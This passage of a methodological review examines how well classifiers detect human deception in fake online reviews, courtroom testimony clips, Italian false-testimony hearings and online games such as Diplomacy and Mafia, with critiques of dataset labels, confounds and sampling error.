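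The employees' praise lacked some of the signs that had identified the paid-for fakes. It had more nouns and adjectives than the customers' reviews and plenty of spatial detail, presumably because hotel employees know the layout. Their attacks on competitors lacked this detail, which fits that explanation. Employees and paid writers both exaggerated the sentiment and used "I" more than customers did.

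Missing spatial detail can thus be a sign that the writer has never been to the place, rather than that the writer is lying. Yelp's fakes may well include many written by owners, staff and friends, and a classifier that relies on this cue would miss them. Still, employees' fakes were almost as easy to separate from customers' reviews as the paid workers' fakes were. If Yelp's filter had caught mostly fakes like the employees', classifiers trained on Yelp should have done better than 68 percent. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the employees also wrote on request, while the customers' reviews came from websites.

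Li and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on reviews of one kind of business work on reviews of others. They trained on hotel reviews, using customers' reviews as the truthful examples and paid workers' reviews as the fakes, and tested on reviews of restaurants and doctors from the same two groups.

| Model and input | Restaurants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, single words | 78.5% | 55.0% |
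| Support vector machine, LIWC | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| Support vector machine, parts of speech | 73.5% | 54.0% |
| SAGE, single words | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| SAGE, LIWC | 74.2% | 64.7% |
| SAGE, parts of speech | 74.6% | 63.4% |

On restaurant reviews, the classifier trained on hotel reviews scored only three points below one trained on restaurant reviews, which got 81.7 percent. Accuracy on reviews of New York hotels was similar, at 79.9 percent. On doctor reviews, the support vector machines were close to chance, although a model trained on doctor reviews reached 74.5 percent. So some of the fake doctor reviews were detectable, but not with what the classifiers had learned from hotel reviews.

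With LIWC, the support vector machine labelled nearly every doctor review fake, so it caught 96.5 percent of the fake ones. Its F1 was 0.67, the same as labelling every review fake would give. The single-word model was slightly more accurate but had a lower F1, 0.62. Li and colleagues suggest that doctor reviews contain more of the features that distinguish fake hotel reviews from real ones.

SAGE, short for sparse additive generative model, tries to separate these effects. It models the logarithm of each word's or feature's frequency, up to a constant, as a sum:

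background + offset for sentiment + offset for type of business + offset for source + interactions

Each review's source is a customer, an employee or a paid worker. If a feature is common in all doctor reviews, the offset for type of business can absorb that, so the feature no longer counts as a sign of lying. This helped when the features were LIWC categories or parts of speech, but not when they were single words, perhaps because too much of the hotel vocabulary never appears in doctor reviews.

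None of these figures is strong evidence of how well the classifiers would work on real sites, because the training and test reviews share the Mechanical Turk confound. That confound may account for some of the 78.5 percent on restaurants.

### Book reviews that someone had paid for

Fornaciari and colleagues looked for fake reviews that had been posted on Amazon. In 2012 newspapers reported that several authors had bought praise for their books on the site or posted it themselves. The crime writer Jeremy Duns, who had been exposing such cases, gave the researchers tips. Four authors had admitted to paying for reviews. Sandra Parker, a professional reviewer, had described her work to reporters, and the researchers could find her Amazon reviews under her name.

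They labelled 776 reviews as fake. These were the five-star reviews of books by the four writers, plus all of Parker's reviews of books in the dataset. For the truthful set, they took 776 reviews of books whose writers had no need to buy reviews, such as Arthur Conan Doyle and Stephen King. They then paid workers on CrowdFlower to write 1,552 fake reviews of the same 52 books, one for each review in the fake and truthful sets.

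These labels are better than a filter's, but calling them a gold standard, as Fornaciari and colleagues do, is generous. Only Parker's reviews come from a known seller. The rest are labelled fake because the book's author bought some reviews, so they surely include a few genuine reviews from readers who liked the book.

The matched datasets allowed four comparisons. All of them used the 150 most informative word, part-of-speech and character sequences and ten-fold cross-validation.

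| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real truths and real fakes | Real truths and real fakes | 89.6% |
| Real truths, paid-for fakes of the suspect books | Real truths and real fakes | 75.8% |
| Real truths, paid-for fakes of the innocent books | Real truths and real fakes | 50.8% |
| Real fakes and paid-for fakes, same books | Real fakes and paid-for fakes | 85.9% |

The fourth comparison used only fake reviews, some from real sites and some paid-for, all of the same books. The classifier told the two kinds apart 86 percent of the time, so they aren't interchangeable.

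The drop from 75.8 to 50.8 percent is more troubling. Paid workers wrote both sets of fakes to the same instructions, and only the books differed. When the training fakes were about the suspect books, the classifier could learn that reviews of those books were probably fake, and in the test set every such review was fake too. When the genuine and fake training reviews were about the same innocent books, the classifier could not use this shortcut, and its accuracy fell. Fornaciari and colleagues conclude that similarity of content affected the results much more than deception did.

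The classifier could have used the same shortcut in the comparison where it reached 89.6 percent, because there too the fake and truthful reviews were about different books. The most frequent phrases in the real fakes include the name of one of the suspect authors. Star ratings also differ: all but one of the fakes have five stars, while 37 percent of the truthful reviews have fewer. Fornaciari and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what training with real fakes can achieve. The result may equally reflect how easily reviews of thrillers by little-known authors can be told from reviews of *The Call of the Wild*.

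The labels in this dataset are worth checking before reuse. Velutharambath and Klinger list it in UNIDECOR as 1,552 truthful and 1,552 deceptive reviews, but Fornaciari and colleagues count only 776 as truthful, because all of the CrowdFlower reviews are fake. If both counts are right, 776 invented reviews are labelled "truthful" in UNIDECOR.

The 50.8 percent accuracy matters most for the dispute about Yelp. It comes from a design like that of the original hotel dataset, with truthful texts and paid-for fakes about the same things, and its test labels don't come from a secret filter. Accuracy still fell to chance, so noise in Yelp's labels is unlikely to be the whole reason the hotel classifier failed there. Most likely, classifiers trained on paid-for fakes learn, to a large extent, to recognise texts written for a crowdsourcing site.

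### Labels from behaviour and from orders for fakes

Researchers who study real sites don't have confessions, so they mostly have to label reviews using something other than the text. Fornaciari and colleagues tried using whether another review of the same book had appeared within two days, whether Amazon had no record of the purchase, and whether the reviewer used a nickname, a clue that turned out to be useless.

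A simple majority vote of the clues was no better. It called 67 percent of the reviews fake and agreed with the known labels 52.6 percent of the time. An algorithm called Learning From Crowds did better by estimating how reliable each clue is. It starts from the probability p that a logistic regression on the text gives, and updates it to

P(fake) = a·p / (a·p + b·(1 − p))

where a is the probability of the observed clues if the review is fake, and b their probability if it is genuine. In a made-up case, p is 0.37. Suppose that 80 percent of fakes and 30 percent of genuine reviews appear in a cluster, and that 70 percent of fakes and 40 percent of genuine reviews have no recorded purchase. For a review with both clues, a = 0.56 and b = 0.12, so the probability rises to 0.73. The algorithm then re-estimates the clues' reliability and the regression from the new probabilities, and repeats.

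The algorithm's labels agreed with the known ones 69 percent of the time, and a classifier trained on them reached 72.2 percent. Fornaciari and colleagues recommend this approach over paying for fakes wherever such clues exist. But the result depended heavily on the starting labels. The successful run started from random labels, 37 percent of them fake, and when the same algorithm started from the majority vote, it got 52 percent.

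According to Velutharambath and Klinger, Yao and colleagues (2017) instead tracked jobs on crowdsourcing sites that asked for fake reviews, and used these to identify deceptive reviewers and their reviews. The resulting dataset is the largest in UNIDECOR, and 14 percent of its reviews are labelled deceptive. An advertisement for fake reviews is much better evidence than an odd posting pattern, but concluding from it that all of a reviewer's other reviews are fake is again an inference.

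Other researchers look for connections between accounts, such as groups of reviewers who target the same products or several accounts with one author, or use graphs that link reviewers, reviews and shops. These methods can catch a campaign even when each review reads like an honest one. They are less useful against an owner who posts one fake review, because they detect coordination and a single review shows little of it.

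The shortage of good labels limits meta-analysis too. In 2026 Loconte and colleagues found that 120 of 289 reports used fake reviews as the deception task, but their figures can't show how well classifiers work on real sites. Their statistical model predicts 83 percent accuracy for data found online and 13 percent for data with weakly supported labels. Nearly all the weakly labelled data was found online, so the model can't separate the two effects.

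### Reviews written by machines

Hovy (2016) generated fake reviews with a statistical language model and tested whether detectors could catch them. Fornaciari and colleagues believe this was the first such experiment on fake reviews. Since then, chatbots have made it easy for anyone to produce a fluent review of a place they have never seen.

A researcher can now build a dataset by collecting reviews from a site and having a language model write the fakes. The labels on the fakes are certain, and the texts cost almost nothing. But the language model wrote every fake, while people wrote most of the genuine reviews, so a classifier trained on this dataset will learn to recognise machine writing. The original hotel dataset has the same flaw, because its fakes all came from Mechanical Turk workers.

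Detecting machine-written reviews is different from detecting deceptive ones. A guest who found the room too small can ask a chatbot to turn three notes into a polite paragraph, and the review will be machine-written but honest. A hotel owner who types out a five-star review of his own hotel is deceiving people without a machine. A detector of machine writing would flag the guest's review as fake and miss the owner's. The people wrongly flagged will mostly be those who need help with writing, such as guests reviewing in a foreign language.

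Reality monitoring, the usual explanation for why fake reviews lack spatial detail, also fits machine-written text badly. A language model has no memory of a stay, whether it is writing for an honest guest or a fraud, and it can add details such as a small bathroom to either review. Kim and colleagues (2017) had already shown a simpler way to get such details into a fake, with a dataset of fake reviews that paraphrase truthful ones. Every detail in such a review may be accurate, and the lie is that the person posting it was there.

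## Can classifiers tell lies from truth in courtroom testimony?

Researchers who study fake reviews rarely know which reviews on a real site are fake. Trials seem to avoid this problem, because people lie in court about serious matters and a judge or jury later decides what happened. The best-known court dataset has 121 short video clips. Researchers who used only the transcripts have reported accuracies from about 50 to 90 percent, and luck could explain part of that range because the dataset is so small.

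### The trial clips

For *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (2015), Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues searched the web for trial recordings in which they could see the speaker's face and hear the words clearly. They kept 61 deceptive and 60 truthful clips of 21 women and 35 men, about 28 seconds on average. Workers on Mechanical Turk transcribed the clips, including every "um" and "uh". The transcripts contain 8,055 words, or about 66 per clip.

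The researchers based the labels on how each case ended. After a guilty verdict, they labelled the defendant's clips deceptive, along with testimony in the defendant's favour. They labelled other witnesses' testimony truthful if the police had verified it. For some suspects, they labelled a denial of the crime deceptive and an answer about facts the police had confirmed truthful. Other truthful clips came from the Innocence Project's website, where exonerated people tell their stories.

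Guilty defendants also say true things. In the deceptive transcript that Pérez-Rosas and colleagues print as a sample, a man denies any part in a woman's disappearance, then says that he phoned another woman and told her he was married. The second statement may be true. A witness who sincerely believes a guilty friend is innocent isn't deceiving anyone either.

The researchers counted the words and word pairs that occurred more than ten times. Two annotators also coded gestures, using 40 possible labels such as a frown or repeated nodding. The researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts clips by a series of yes-or-no tests, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many such trees, on these inputs. They tested the models on each clip after training them on the other 120, a method called leave-one-out cross-validation.

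| Input | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 60.3% | 56.2% |
| Word pairs | 53.7% | 51.2% |
| Single words and word pairs | 60.3% | 50.4% |
| Facial displays | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| Hand gestures | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| Everything | 75.2% | 50.4% |

With all the inputs, a single decision tree had an accuracy of 75.2 percent, while a random forest had 50.4 percent, the same as calling every clip deceptive. A forest usually does better than one tree, so the 75 percent looks fragile. Removing word pairs, which were nearly useless alone, lowered the tree's accuracy by eight points.

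Three volunteers judged the same clips. They were right 48 to 55 percent of the time from the transcripts and 54 to 60 percent from the full video. On the transcripts, the best volunteer got 66 clips right and the best classifier got 73.

### Sampling error

An accuracy measured on a few clips would have come out differently on another few clips of the same kind. For an accuracy p measured on n independent clips, the 95 percent interval is approximately

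p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 75 percent on 121 clips has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 67 to 83 percent. The best transcript accuracy, 60.3 percent, has an interval of 52 to 69 percent and is the highest of six text results. If six classifiers guessed independently at random on 121 clips, the best would average about 56 percent.

These intervals are too narrow, because clips of the same speaker aren't independent. A classifier that misjudges someone once will probably do so again. A standard correction replaces n with

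n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average number of clips per speaker, here about 2.2, and ρ is the correlation between results on clips of the same speaker. If ρ is 0.5, the 121 clips are worth about 77 independent ones, and the margin on 75 percent grows to about 10 points. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 56, and the margin is 11 points. It would be wider still if a few speakers supplied many of the clips, as they seem to have done.

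For a margin of 3 points, researchers would need about 800 independent clips.

### The same speaker in training and test

When only one clip is left out for testing, the speaker's other clips stay in the training data. A classifier can then label the test clip by recognising the speaker, just as it could recognise someone who had written many fake reviews. It may use the victim's name in a transcript, or the face or the courtroom in a video.

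In *Deception Detection in Videos*, Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017) warned that many of the 58 people in the dataset were either deceptive in all their clips or truthful in all of them. They put all of a person's clips in the same fold, so that nobody appeared in both training and test, and dropped 17 clips with scene changes or editing. Their automatic system still reached an AUC of 0.88, and 0.92 with hand-coded facial expressions. The transcripts contributed little to these results. The system scored 0.86 without them, and seven kinds of classifier trained on the transcripts alone had AUCs from 0.47 to 0.66, where guessing gives about 0.5.

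Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2022), from the group that built the dataset, separated training and test speakers more thoroughly in *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*. They combined each speaker's clips and predicted one label per speaker, partly because nobody can be certain of the truth of every clip. By their count, the dataset had 59 speakers, 24 of them deceptive. They trained on 58 speakers and tested on the remaining one.

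The study's best result from hand-made transcripts classified 38 of 59 speakers correctly, or 64.4 percent. Calling everyone truthful gets 35 right, or 59.3 percent. The confidence interval around 64.4 percent runs from 52 to 77 percent, so the test doesn't show that the text classifier does better than that guess.

Facial features again did much better. Hand-coded facial displays gave 80.8 percent accuracy, and adding pitch and the lengths of pauses raised this to 83.1 percent. When software detected the facial movements instead, the best accuracy from the face alone was 61.6 percent. Şen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to poor video quality. The annotators watched whole clips, so they may also have formed an impression of who was lying and coded ambiguous expressions to match. The fully automatic system reached 72.9 percent, with a margin of 11 points.

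(Şen and colleagues report human accuracies of 64 percent on text and 72 percent on full video, higher than in 2015. All of the individual scores are multiples of one thirteenth, which is odd for a test on 59 people, so the comparison with the classifiers is doubtful.)

### Accuracies above 90 percent

Other researchers have claimed near-perfect results on the same clips. *Voting-based Multimodal Automatic Deception Detection* (2023) lists a 2017 result of 96.4 percent by Gogate and colleagues, who got 83.8 percent from text alone. Venkatesh and colleagues reported 97 percent. Şen and colleagues say that Venkatesh's team and another team that reported 84 percent appear to have trained on other clips of the speakers they tested.

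Speaker overlap doesn't explain every high score. In *A Deep Learning Approach for Multimodal Deception Detection*, Krishnamurthy, Majumder and colleagues (2018) reported 96.1 percent overall and 90.2 percent from transcripts alone, and they say they divided the folds by speaker. Neural networks turn each transcript, soundtrack and video into 300 numbers, and another network predicts the label from these numbers and the hand-coded expressions.

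Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't state whether they kept the test clips out of the first step. If they trained the networks in that step on all 121 clips, the features for a test clip could already reflect its label. When they replaced the features with random numbers, accuracy fell to between 44 and 49 percent. This rules out an obvious leak in the second step but doesn't test the first. They reached 90 percent from text only by adjusting the word embeddings during training, on a dataset of about 8,000 words. With fixed embeddings, they reached 80 percent.

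Later results make the 96 percent harder to believe. Krishnamurthy and colleagues got 93 percent from video alone, while the video-only networks in *Flexible-modal Deception Detection with Audio-Visual Adapter* (2023) reached 59 to 61 percent. On transcripts, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) reports 64 percent for a convolutional network, the type Krishnamurthy's team had used for text. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 76 percent and a prompted GPT-4o reached 80. Miah's team used four folds with balanced labels, but balancing labels doesn't by itself keep the same speaker from appearing in both training and test data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warned that their models could overfit such a small dataset and might do worse elsewhere.

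### The speaker's sex as a shortcut

Even when no speaker appears in both training and test, a classifier can use anything that liars in the dataset have in common. One such trait is sex. Ara Mambreyan's project summary, *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, reports that 64.5 percent of the 76 clips of women are lies, compared with 26.7 percent of the 45 clips of men. Calling every woman a liar and every man truthful would therefore label 82 of the 121 clips correctly, or 68 percent, which is higher than the accuracy Pérez-Rosas and colleagues got from the transcripts.

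Mambreyan and Punskaya (2022), in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, trained a classifier to recognise the speaker's sex from movement in the video, then counted speakers it labelled female as lying and speakers it labelled male as truthful. This method was right 64.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for a classifier trained on the real lie and truth labels, although the ordinary classifier ranked the clips better (an AUC of 0.69 compared with 0.59). On a dataset without this link between sex and lying, the methods did no better than chance.

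Mambreyan and Punskaya conclude that dataset bias can explain recent results in the field. The speakers' sex alone probably can't explain them, because in Mambreyan's tests with hand-coded expressions as input, classifiers trained on the lie labels scored 72 to 78 percent, while those trained on sex scored 60 to 65 percent.

The sex bias also nearly disappears when each speaker counts once. In Şen and colleagues' data, 11 of 23 women and 13 of 36 men are deceptive, so labeling every woman deceptive and every man truthful gets 34 of 59 speakers right, one fewer than labeling everyone truthful. Those 11 women supply most of the deceptive clips (about 49, or roughly four each), so the bias seems to result largely from counting the same people several times.

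### Denials and stories

Word choice may give classifiers another shortcut. Şen and colleagues ranked words by how much more often deceptive speakers used them than truthful speakers did. "Not" came first, and "no", "n't" and "never" also appeared on the list. Truthful speakers used words such as "started", "through", "when" and "years" more often. Şen and colleagues comment that the deceptive speakers often denied accusations, while the truthful ones explained past events.

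This difference follows from how the researchers chose the clips. The guilty defendants deny the charges, while the witnesses and exonerated people recount events. An innocent defendant would deny a charge in much the same words as a guilty one, so a classifier that relies on the word "not" would label both denials as lies.

The results from the automatic transcripts are also suspicious. These transcripts had about six errors for every ten words and included the interviewer's speech, yet a neural network trained on them scored 71.8 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for the same kind of network trained on the careful transcripts. The difference is about five speakers, so it may be luck. If it isn't, the interviewer's questions may have helped the network, since a lawyer cross-examining a defendant says different things from someone interviewing an exonerated man.

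### The Italian hearings

DeCour, an Italian dataset, avoids some of these problems. Fornaciari and Poesio (2012) built it from transcripts of hearings in criminal cases about false testimony and calumny, the crime of falsely accusing someone. It covers 35 hearings in four courts, with 31 speakers, four of whom testified twice.

In these cases the lie is the crime, so a court that convicts has to identify which of the defendant's statements were false. The judgments reproduce the lies almost word for word, so Fornaciari and Poesio could label each utterance true, false or uncertain, instead of labelling everything a person said based on a verdict on some other crime.

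True and false utterances can also come from the same person in the same hearing. A classifier would gain nothing by distinguishing defendants from witnesses, and recognising the speaker would help only to the extent that some speakers lied more than others. The labels still depend on the court being right about the facts and about whether the speaker knew them.

In *Automatic deception detection in Italian court cases* (2013), Fornaciari and Poesio applied existing and new methods to these utterances and report accuracy clearly above chance. They also tested more uniform subsets, such as speakers of the same sex, age or native language. Because DeCour consists only of text, it provides better evidence than the American-style trial clips that wording can carry some information about lies told in court. But all the defendants in DeCour were convicted, so it can't show how often a classifier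 would label an honest defendant a liar.

### Court data as a test of transfer

Training a classifier on hotel reviews and testing it on the trial clips avoids speaker overlap, because none of the speakers wrote the reviews, but the dataset's small size is still a problem. A measured accuracy of 65 percent would have a margin of error of at least 8 points, so the test could detect a drop from 90 percent to chance but could not reliably detect a drop of five points. Velutharambath and Klinger included the trial transcripts when they tested transfer across datasets, and they found limited transfer between domains.

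Training a classifier on the clips and testing it on other data is even harder. Şen and colleagues' word-count classifier can use only the 134 different words that occur often enough, and many of them reflect whether the speaker is denying something or recounting it.

Randomly mistaken labels would lower a good classifier's score only moderately. If one label in ten were wrong, a classifier that was right 75 percent of the time would score 70 percent. The link between labels and courtroom roles can distort the result more, and in either direction. For example, a classifier trained on another dataset might have learned that liars use more negations. It might then do well on the trial clips only because guilty defendants deny their crimes. To find out whether it had detected the lies, researchers would also need many denials by innocent defendants.

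## Can classifiers find lies in online games and conversations?

A guilty verdict rarely establishes which of a defendant's sentences were lies. Games can provide better labels. In some studies the players marked their own lies as they told them, and in other games the rules require certain players to deceive the rest. Players also choose when to lie and what about, because they want to win, whereas most laboratory participants lie because an experimenter told them to. (Everyone knows that lying is part of the game, though, so a player who gets caught risks little beyond losing.)

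Even with these labels, most classifiers have done only slightly better than chance. One classifier that combines a message's wording with the likely consequences of what it proposes looks much more precise, but its best result is based on only about 20 messages.

### Lies that the senders marked

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and try to capture 18 of the 34 supply centres. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their moves simultaneously. There are no dice, so players often need one another's help to win battles, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

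In *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), players in 12 games marked each message they sent as truthful or a lie, and each message they received as seeming truthful or not. Senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages, or 4.9 percent, as lies. One was a message from Russia to Turkey that an honest player could also have written word for word: "Also I will move Ukraine to gal. Could you support me there?"

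These labels come from the senders, who alone know what they believed, but they don't cover all deception. Peskov and colleagues told players that someone who lies typically says what they know to be false in order to deceive the listener. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of an AI system's Diplomacy play, points out that some top players deceive others without ever saying anything untrue. Players following Peskov and colleagues' definition would label such messages truthful.

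Peskov and colleagues trained several classifiers, including LSTMs, which are neural networks that read a text word by word and carry a summary forward. They tested the classifiers with and without the earlier messages in the conversation, and with and without the difference in power between the two players, measured in supply centres. According to *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the LSTM that had both caught 17 percent of the lies, and 26 percent of its accusations were right. The human receivers caught 20 percent of the lies, and 25 percent of their accusations were right.

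The F1 on lies was 0.21 for the LSTM and 0.23 for the receivers, compared with about 0.10 for calling every message a lie. If between 5 and 8 percent of the test messages were lies, the macro F1 would be 0.58 or 0.59 for both, compared with just under 0.5 for calling every message truthful. So the classifier nearly matched people who knew the whole game and had good reason to be suspicious, though they were wrong in three of every four accusations.

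A later system, *PU-Lie* (2025), treats the messages nobody marked as lies as a mix of truths and lies, not as all true. Its reported macro F1 of 0.60 is hardly an improvement.

### Secret roles

In the game of Mafia, the labels come from the players' assigned roles. Each player is secretly and randomly made a member of the Mafia or one of the townsfolk. The Mafia know one another, while the townsfolk know only their own role. The players discuss whom they suspect and vote someone out each day, and the Mafia eliminate someone each night. To survive, the Mafia have to pretend that they are looking for the Mafia too.

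de Ruiter and Kachergis (2018), in *The Mafiascum Dataset*, collected over 700 games from an internet forum where one day in the game usually lasts two weeks. They merged everything a player posted during a game into one document and labelled it by the player's role. They discarded posts from the 24 hours before each player's last post, because people who have just been voted out no longer need to pretend. This left 9,676 documents from 685 games, averaging 3,940 words. (The average of nearly 4,700 for this dataset in UNIDECOR presumably counts punctuation marks as well.)

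Assigning roles at random removes a confound that was present in the trial clips. Recognising a writer does little to help a classifier when the same person can be in the Mafia in one game and a townsperson in the next.

The researchers trained a logistic regression on 20 hand-picked cues and the average of each document's word embeddings. Its AUC was 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. Its average precision, which averages precision over all possible cut-offs, was 0.29, compared with 0.23 for guessing.

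Longer documents were somewhat easier to classify. The AUC was 0.55 for documents under 1,000 words and 0.65 for those of 5,000 words or more. De Ruiter and Kachergis's abstract gives 0.68 for the long documents, but that figure matches the result for documents of 5,000 to 6,999 words. For documents of 9,000 to 10,999 words, the AUC fell to 0.59.

Eighteen of the cues came from a meta-analysis of earlier research on lying. Only six differed significantly between the roles, and de Ruiter and Kachergis write that four of those pointed the opposite way from the meta-analysis. For example, deceivers used "but" more often, whereas the meta-analysis found that they use it less. But the caption of their table of cues reverses the directions, and if the caption is right, four of the six agree with the meta-analysis. The differences are very small either way. The AUCs of individual cues all fell between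 0.453 and 0.552, where 0.5 is chance.

Players in deceptive roles also say things that aren't lies. A Mafia player may apologise for posting late, make a joke and correctly point out that a townsperson has contradicted himself, all of which is labelled "deceptive". A classifier trained on such labels may learn to recognise caution, or knowledge that the townsfolk don't have. The Mafia wrote longer posts but posted less often, which de Ruiter and Kachergis think could mean they hold back in some situations. Townsfolk can lie too. *CSP4SDG* (2025), a paper on working out players' roles, mentions innocent players who claimed to be Mafia for fun.

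Classifiers can use an even easier shortcut in some game communities. On Epicmafia, another Mafia site, the best strategy for a townsperson with a special role is often to announce it at once. If nobody disputes the claim, the player is almost certainly innocent, and a classifier can learn this without detecting any lies. Such confirmations are rarer on Mafiascum, and de Ruiter and Kachergis found none in a random sample of five thirteen-player games.

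### Signs of a coming betrayal

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, took their labels from players' moves in 249 online games of Diplomacy. The games contained 145,000 messages and a record of every move, which showed when players supported each other's armies and when they attacked.

The researchers looked for established friendships, in which two players had helped each other repeatedly over at least three seasons of the game. If the friendship then ended in at least two hostile acts, they called it a betrayal. They matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game, and used only messages from before the last friendly act.

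The signs of a coming betrayal were differences between the two players, which a classifier can't detect if it processes one message at a time. In friendships that ended in betrayal, the future betrayer wrote more positively than the victim and was slightly more polite, while the victim talked more about plans. The matched friendships showed no such imbalance. As the betrayal came closer, the betrayer became less polite and the victim more so.

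The signal is weak, though. A logistic regression given language features from both players predicted whether a friendship would end in betrayal with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent for chance. No game appeared in both the training and test sets. In a second test, the classifier tried to identify the season just before the last friendly act. Such seasons made up 14 percent of the total. Its F1 score was 0.31, compared with 0.25 for picking every season.

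Niculae and colleagues say the classifier does better than the players, who failed to see the betrayals coming. This comparison is unfair to the players. A player who saw an attack coming would probably have stopped helping the other side, and the friendship would then not have counted as a betrayal. The dataset therefore contains mostly cases in which players were fooled.

It's also unclear whether the language reflects a plan to betray. The betrayer may not yet have decided to attack when the messages were written, in which case the messages weren't deceptive. Niculae and colleagues suggest that a partner's impolite requests could make the alliance less valuable and so lead to the betrayal. That would make the classifier useful for detecting troubled alliances, but not lies.

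### Reading the earlier messages

If a message's meaning depends on the conversation around it, giving the classifier that conversation might help. Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) tried this in *Looking Into The Past*, using 2,384 messages from 20 games of Avalon, another game with secret roles. People had labelled each message, and 18 percent were deceptive. Both sides have reason to lie, because the good side loses if the evil players identify one of its characters, Merlin.

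Clay and colleagues had too few labelled messages to train on, so they trained a support vector machine and two transformers on Mafia games run under controlled conditions for *Putting the Con in Context* (Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero, 2022). They labelled everything written by a player in the mafia role as deceptive. The test on Avalon therefore required the classifiers to transfer both to a different game and from detecting deceptive roles to detecting individual lies.

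None of the three models could tell lies from truthful messages. Without the earlier messages, all three had an accuracy of 82 percent, which is what calling every message truthful would get. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truths recognised, was at or just below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Adding the earlier messages didn't help. When the researchers changed the input layout to match a chatbot prompt, one of the transformers, ModernBERT, started calling every message deceptive. Its accuracy fell to 18 percent, while its balanced accuracy stayed at 50 percent.

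They also gave the messages to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a large language model from Google, without training it on the task. Its accuracy rose from 37.8 to 69.5 percent when it could read the earlier messages, and Clay and colleagues conclude that this context improves detection. But balanced accuracy rose only from 52.0 to 52.5 percent. These figures imply that Gemini caught about 74 percent of lies and recognised 30 percent of truths without the context, and caught 26 percent of lies and recognised 79 percent of truths with it. The context led Gemini to label more messages as true, which raises accuracy when most messages are true, but it barely improved Gemini's ability to tell lies from truths.

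### Working out who would gain

Even the whole conversation may not be enough to reveal a lie. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) includes an exchange from the first turn of a Diplomacy game in which France tells England that Germany wanted France to attack England. According to the commentary, this is a lie, and France itself wanted the attack. England finds it believable because Germany has been urging England to deal with France first. The evidence against France would be in its messages to Germany, which England can't read.

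A player in England's position can still ask who would gain if the message were a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues built a classifier called CTRL-D on this idea. It first translates a message into the moves that the sender proposes and promises. It then uses part of Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy about as well as people do, to estimate how good different moves would be for each player. In the formulas below, u is a player's estimated future reward, the first item in brackets is what the receiver does, and the second is what the sender does:

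bait = u_receiver(accept, keep promise) − u_receiver(own plan, keep promise)

switch = u_receiver(accept, keep promise) − u_receiver(accept, betray)

edge = u_sender(accept, betray) − u_sender(own plan, betray)

Bait is what the receiver would gain by accepting an honest offer, switch is what the receiver would lose if the sender broke the promise, and edge is what the sender would gain from being believed. In one example, Austria asks Italy, which had been planning to attack Vienna, to support its army in Serbia. If Austria is honest, Italy gains 0.054 by helping. If Austria attacks Trieste instead, Italy ends up 0.102 worse off than if Austria had kept its word, and Austria gains 0.011 from Italy's help. A neural network combines these three values with a BERT embedding of the message and estimates the probability of a lie.

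Wongkamjan and colleagues trained CTRL-D on about 1,800 of Peskov and colleagues' messages and tested it on 1,000 others, 80 of them lies.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 on lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human receivers | 0.252 | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| LSTM with earlier messages and power | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.1, judging the message | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1, comparing promised and predicted moves | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |
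| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| CTRL-D, only messages that propose moves | 0.868 | 0.413 | 0.560 |

CTRL-D has by far the best F1, but its precision of 0.95 is based on 20 messages it flagged as lies, 19 of which were lies. The 95 percent confidence interval for that precision runs from about 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. The training and test messages also came from the same 12 games, so some test messages may continue conversations that the classifier had trained on.

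The comparison also doesn't establish that the three values made the difference, because the main results don't include the obvious control, the same network with the BERT embedding alone. The higher F1 on messages that propose moves is consistent with the values helping, but such messages may also be easier to judge from their wording. Giving a system information about the game is not enough by itself. The language model Llama 3.1 received the board position and the moves that Cicero predicted, and when it judged messages directly, it called 45.5 percent of them lies.

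A second test used a much larger collection of online games without lie labels. To check the messages CTRL-D had flagged, people compared the sender's promises with the moves the sender then made. They judged 73 percent of the flags correct. This result is more encouraging because the games were new. But a broken promise isn't always a lie, since a player can mean what he says and change his mind before the turn ends.

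### What makes dialogue harder to transfer to

Hotel reviews average more than a hundred words, while a message in a game may have five. In "yeah I dont mind support", a truthful reply from the Diplomacy dataset, the single "I" makes 20 percent of the words first-person pronouns. Such percentages are fairly stable in reviews but vary widely in messages this short, so a cut-off that works on reviews is of little use for game messages.

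Lies are much rarer in Diplomacy than in the hotel dataset, so a classifier trained on the hotel reviews would probably label many honest messages as lies. A classifier trained on Diplomacy messages may catch no lies at all, as happened with Velutharambath and Klinger's RoBERTa.

The label "deceptive" also applies to a single message in Peskov and colleagues' data but to everything a player wrote during a game in the Mafiascum data. A classifier that is trained on one and fails on the other may still have learned its own task well. Pooling the datasets can also remove information a reader would need. Clay and colleagues note that UNIDECOR doesn't keep the Mafiascum texts in their original order, so a classifier trained on it can't learn how a player's story changed.

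Game state makes up for some of this, but only in games where a program can estimate the value of each move. CTRL-D can't calculate its three values for a lie that doesn't propose a move. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal it could translate into moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest trying the method on Avalon next, but expect scams to be much harder because the possible actions are open-ended.

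## How much accuracy is lost on a new topic or a new dataset?

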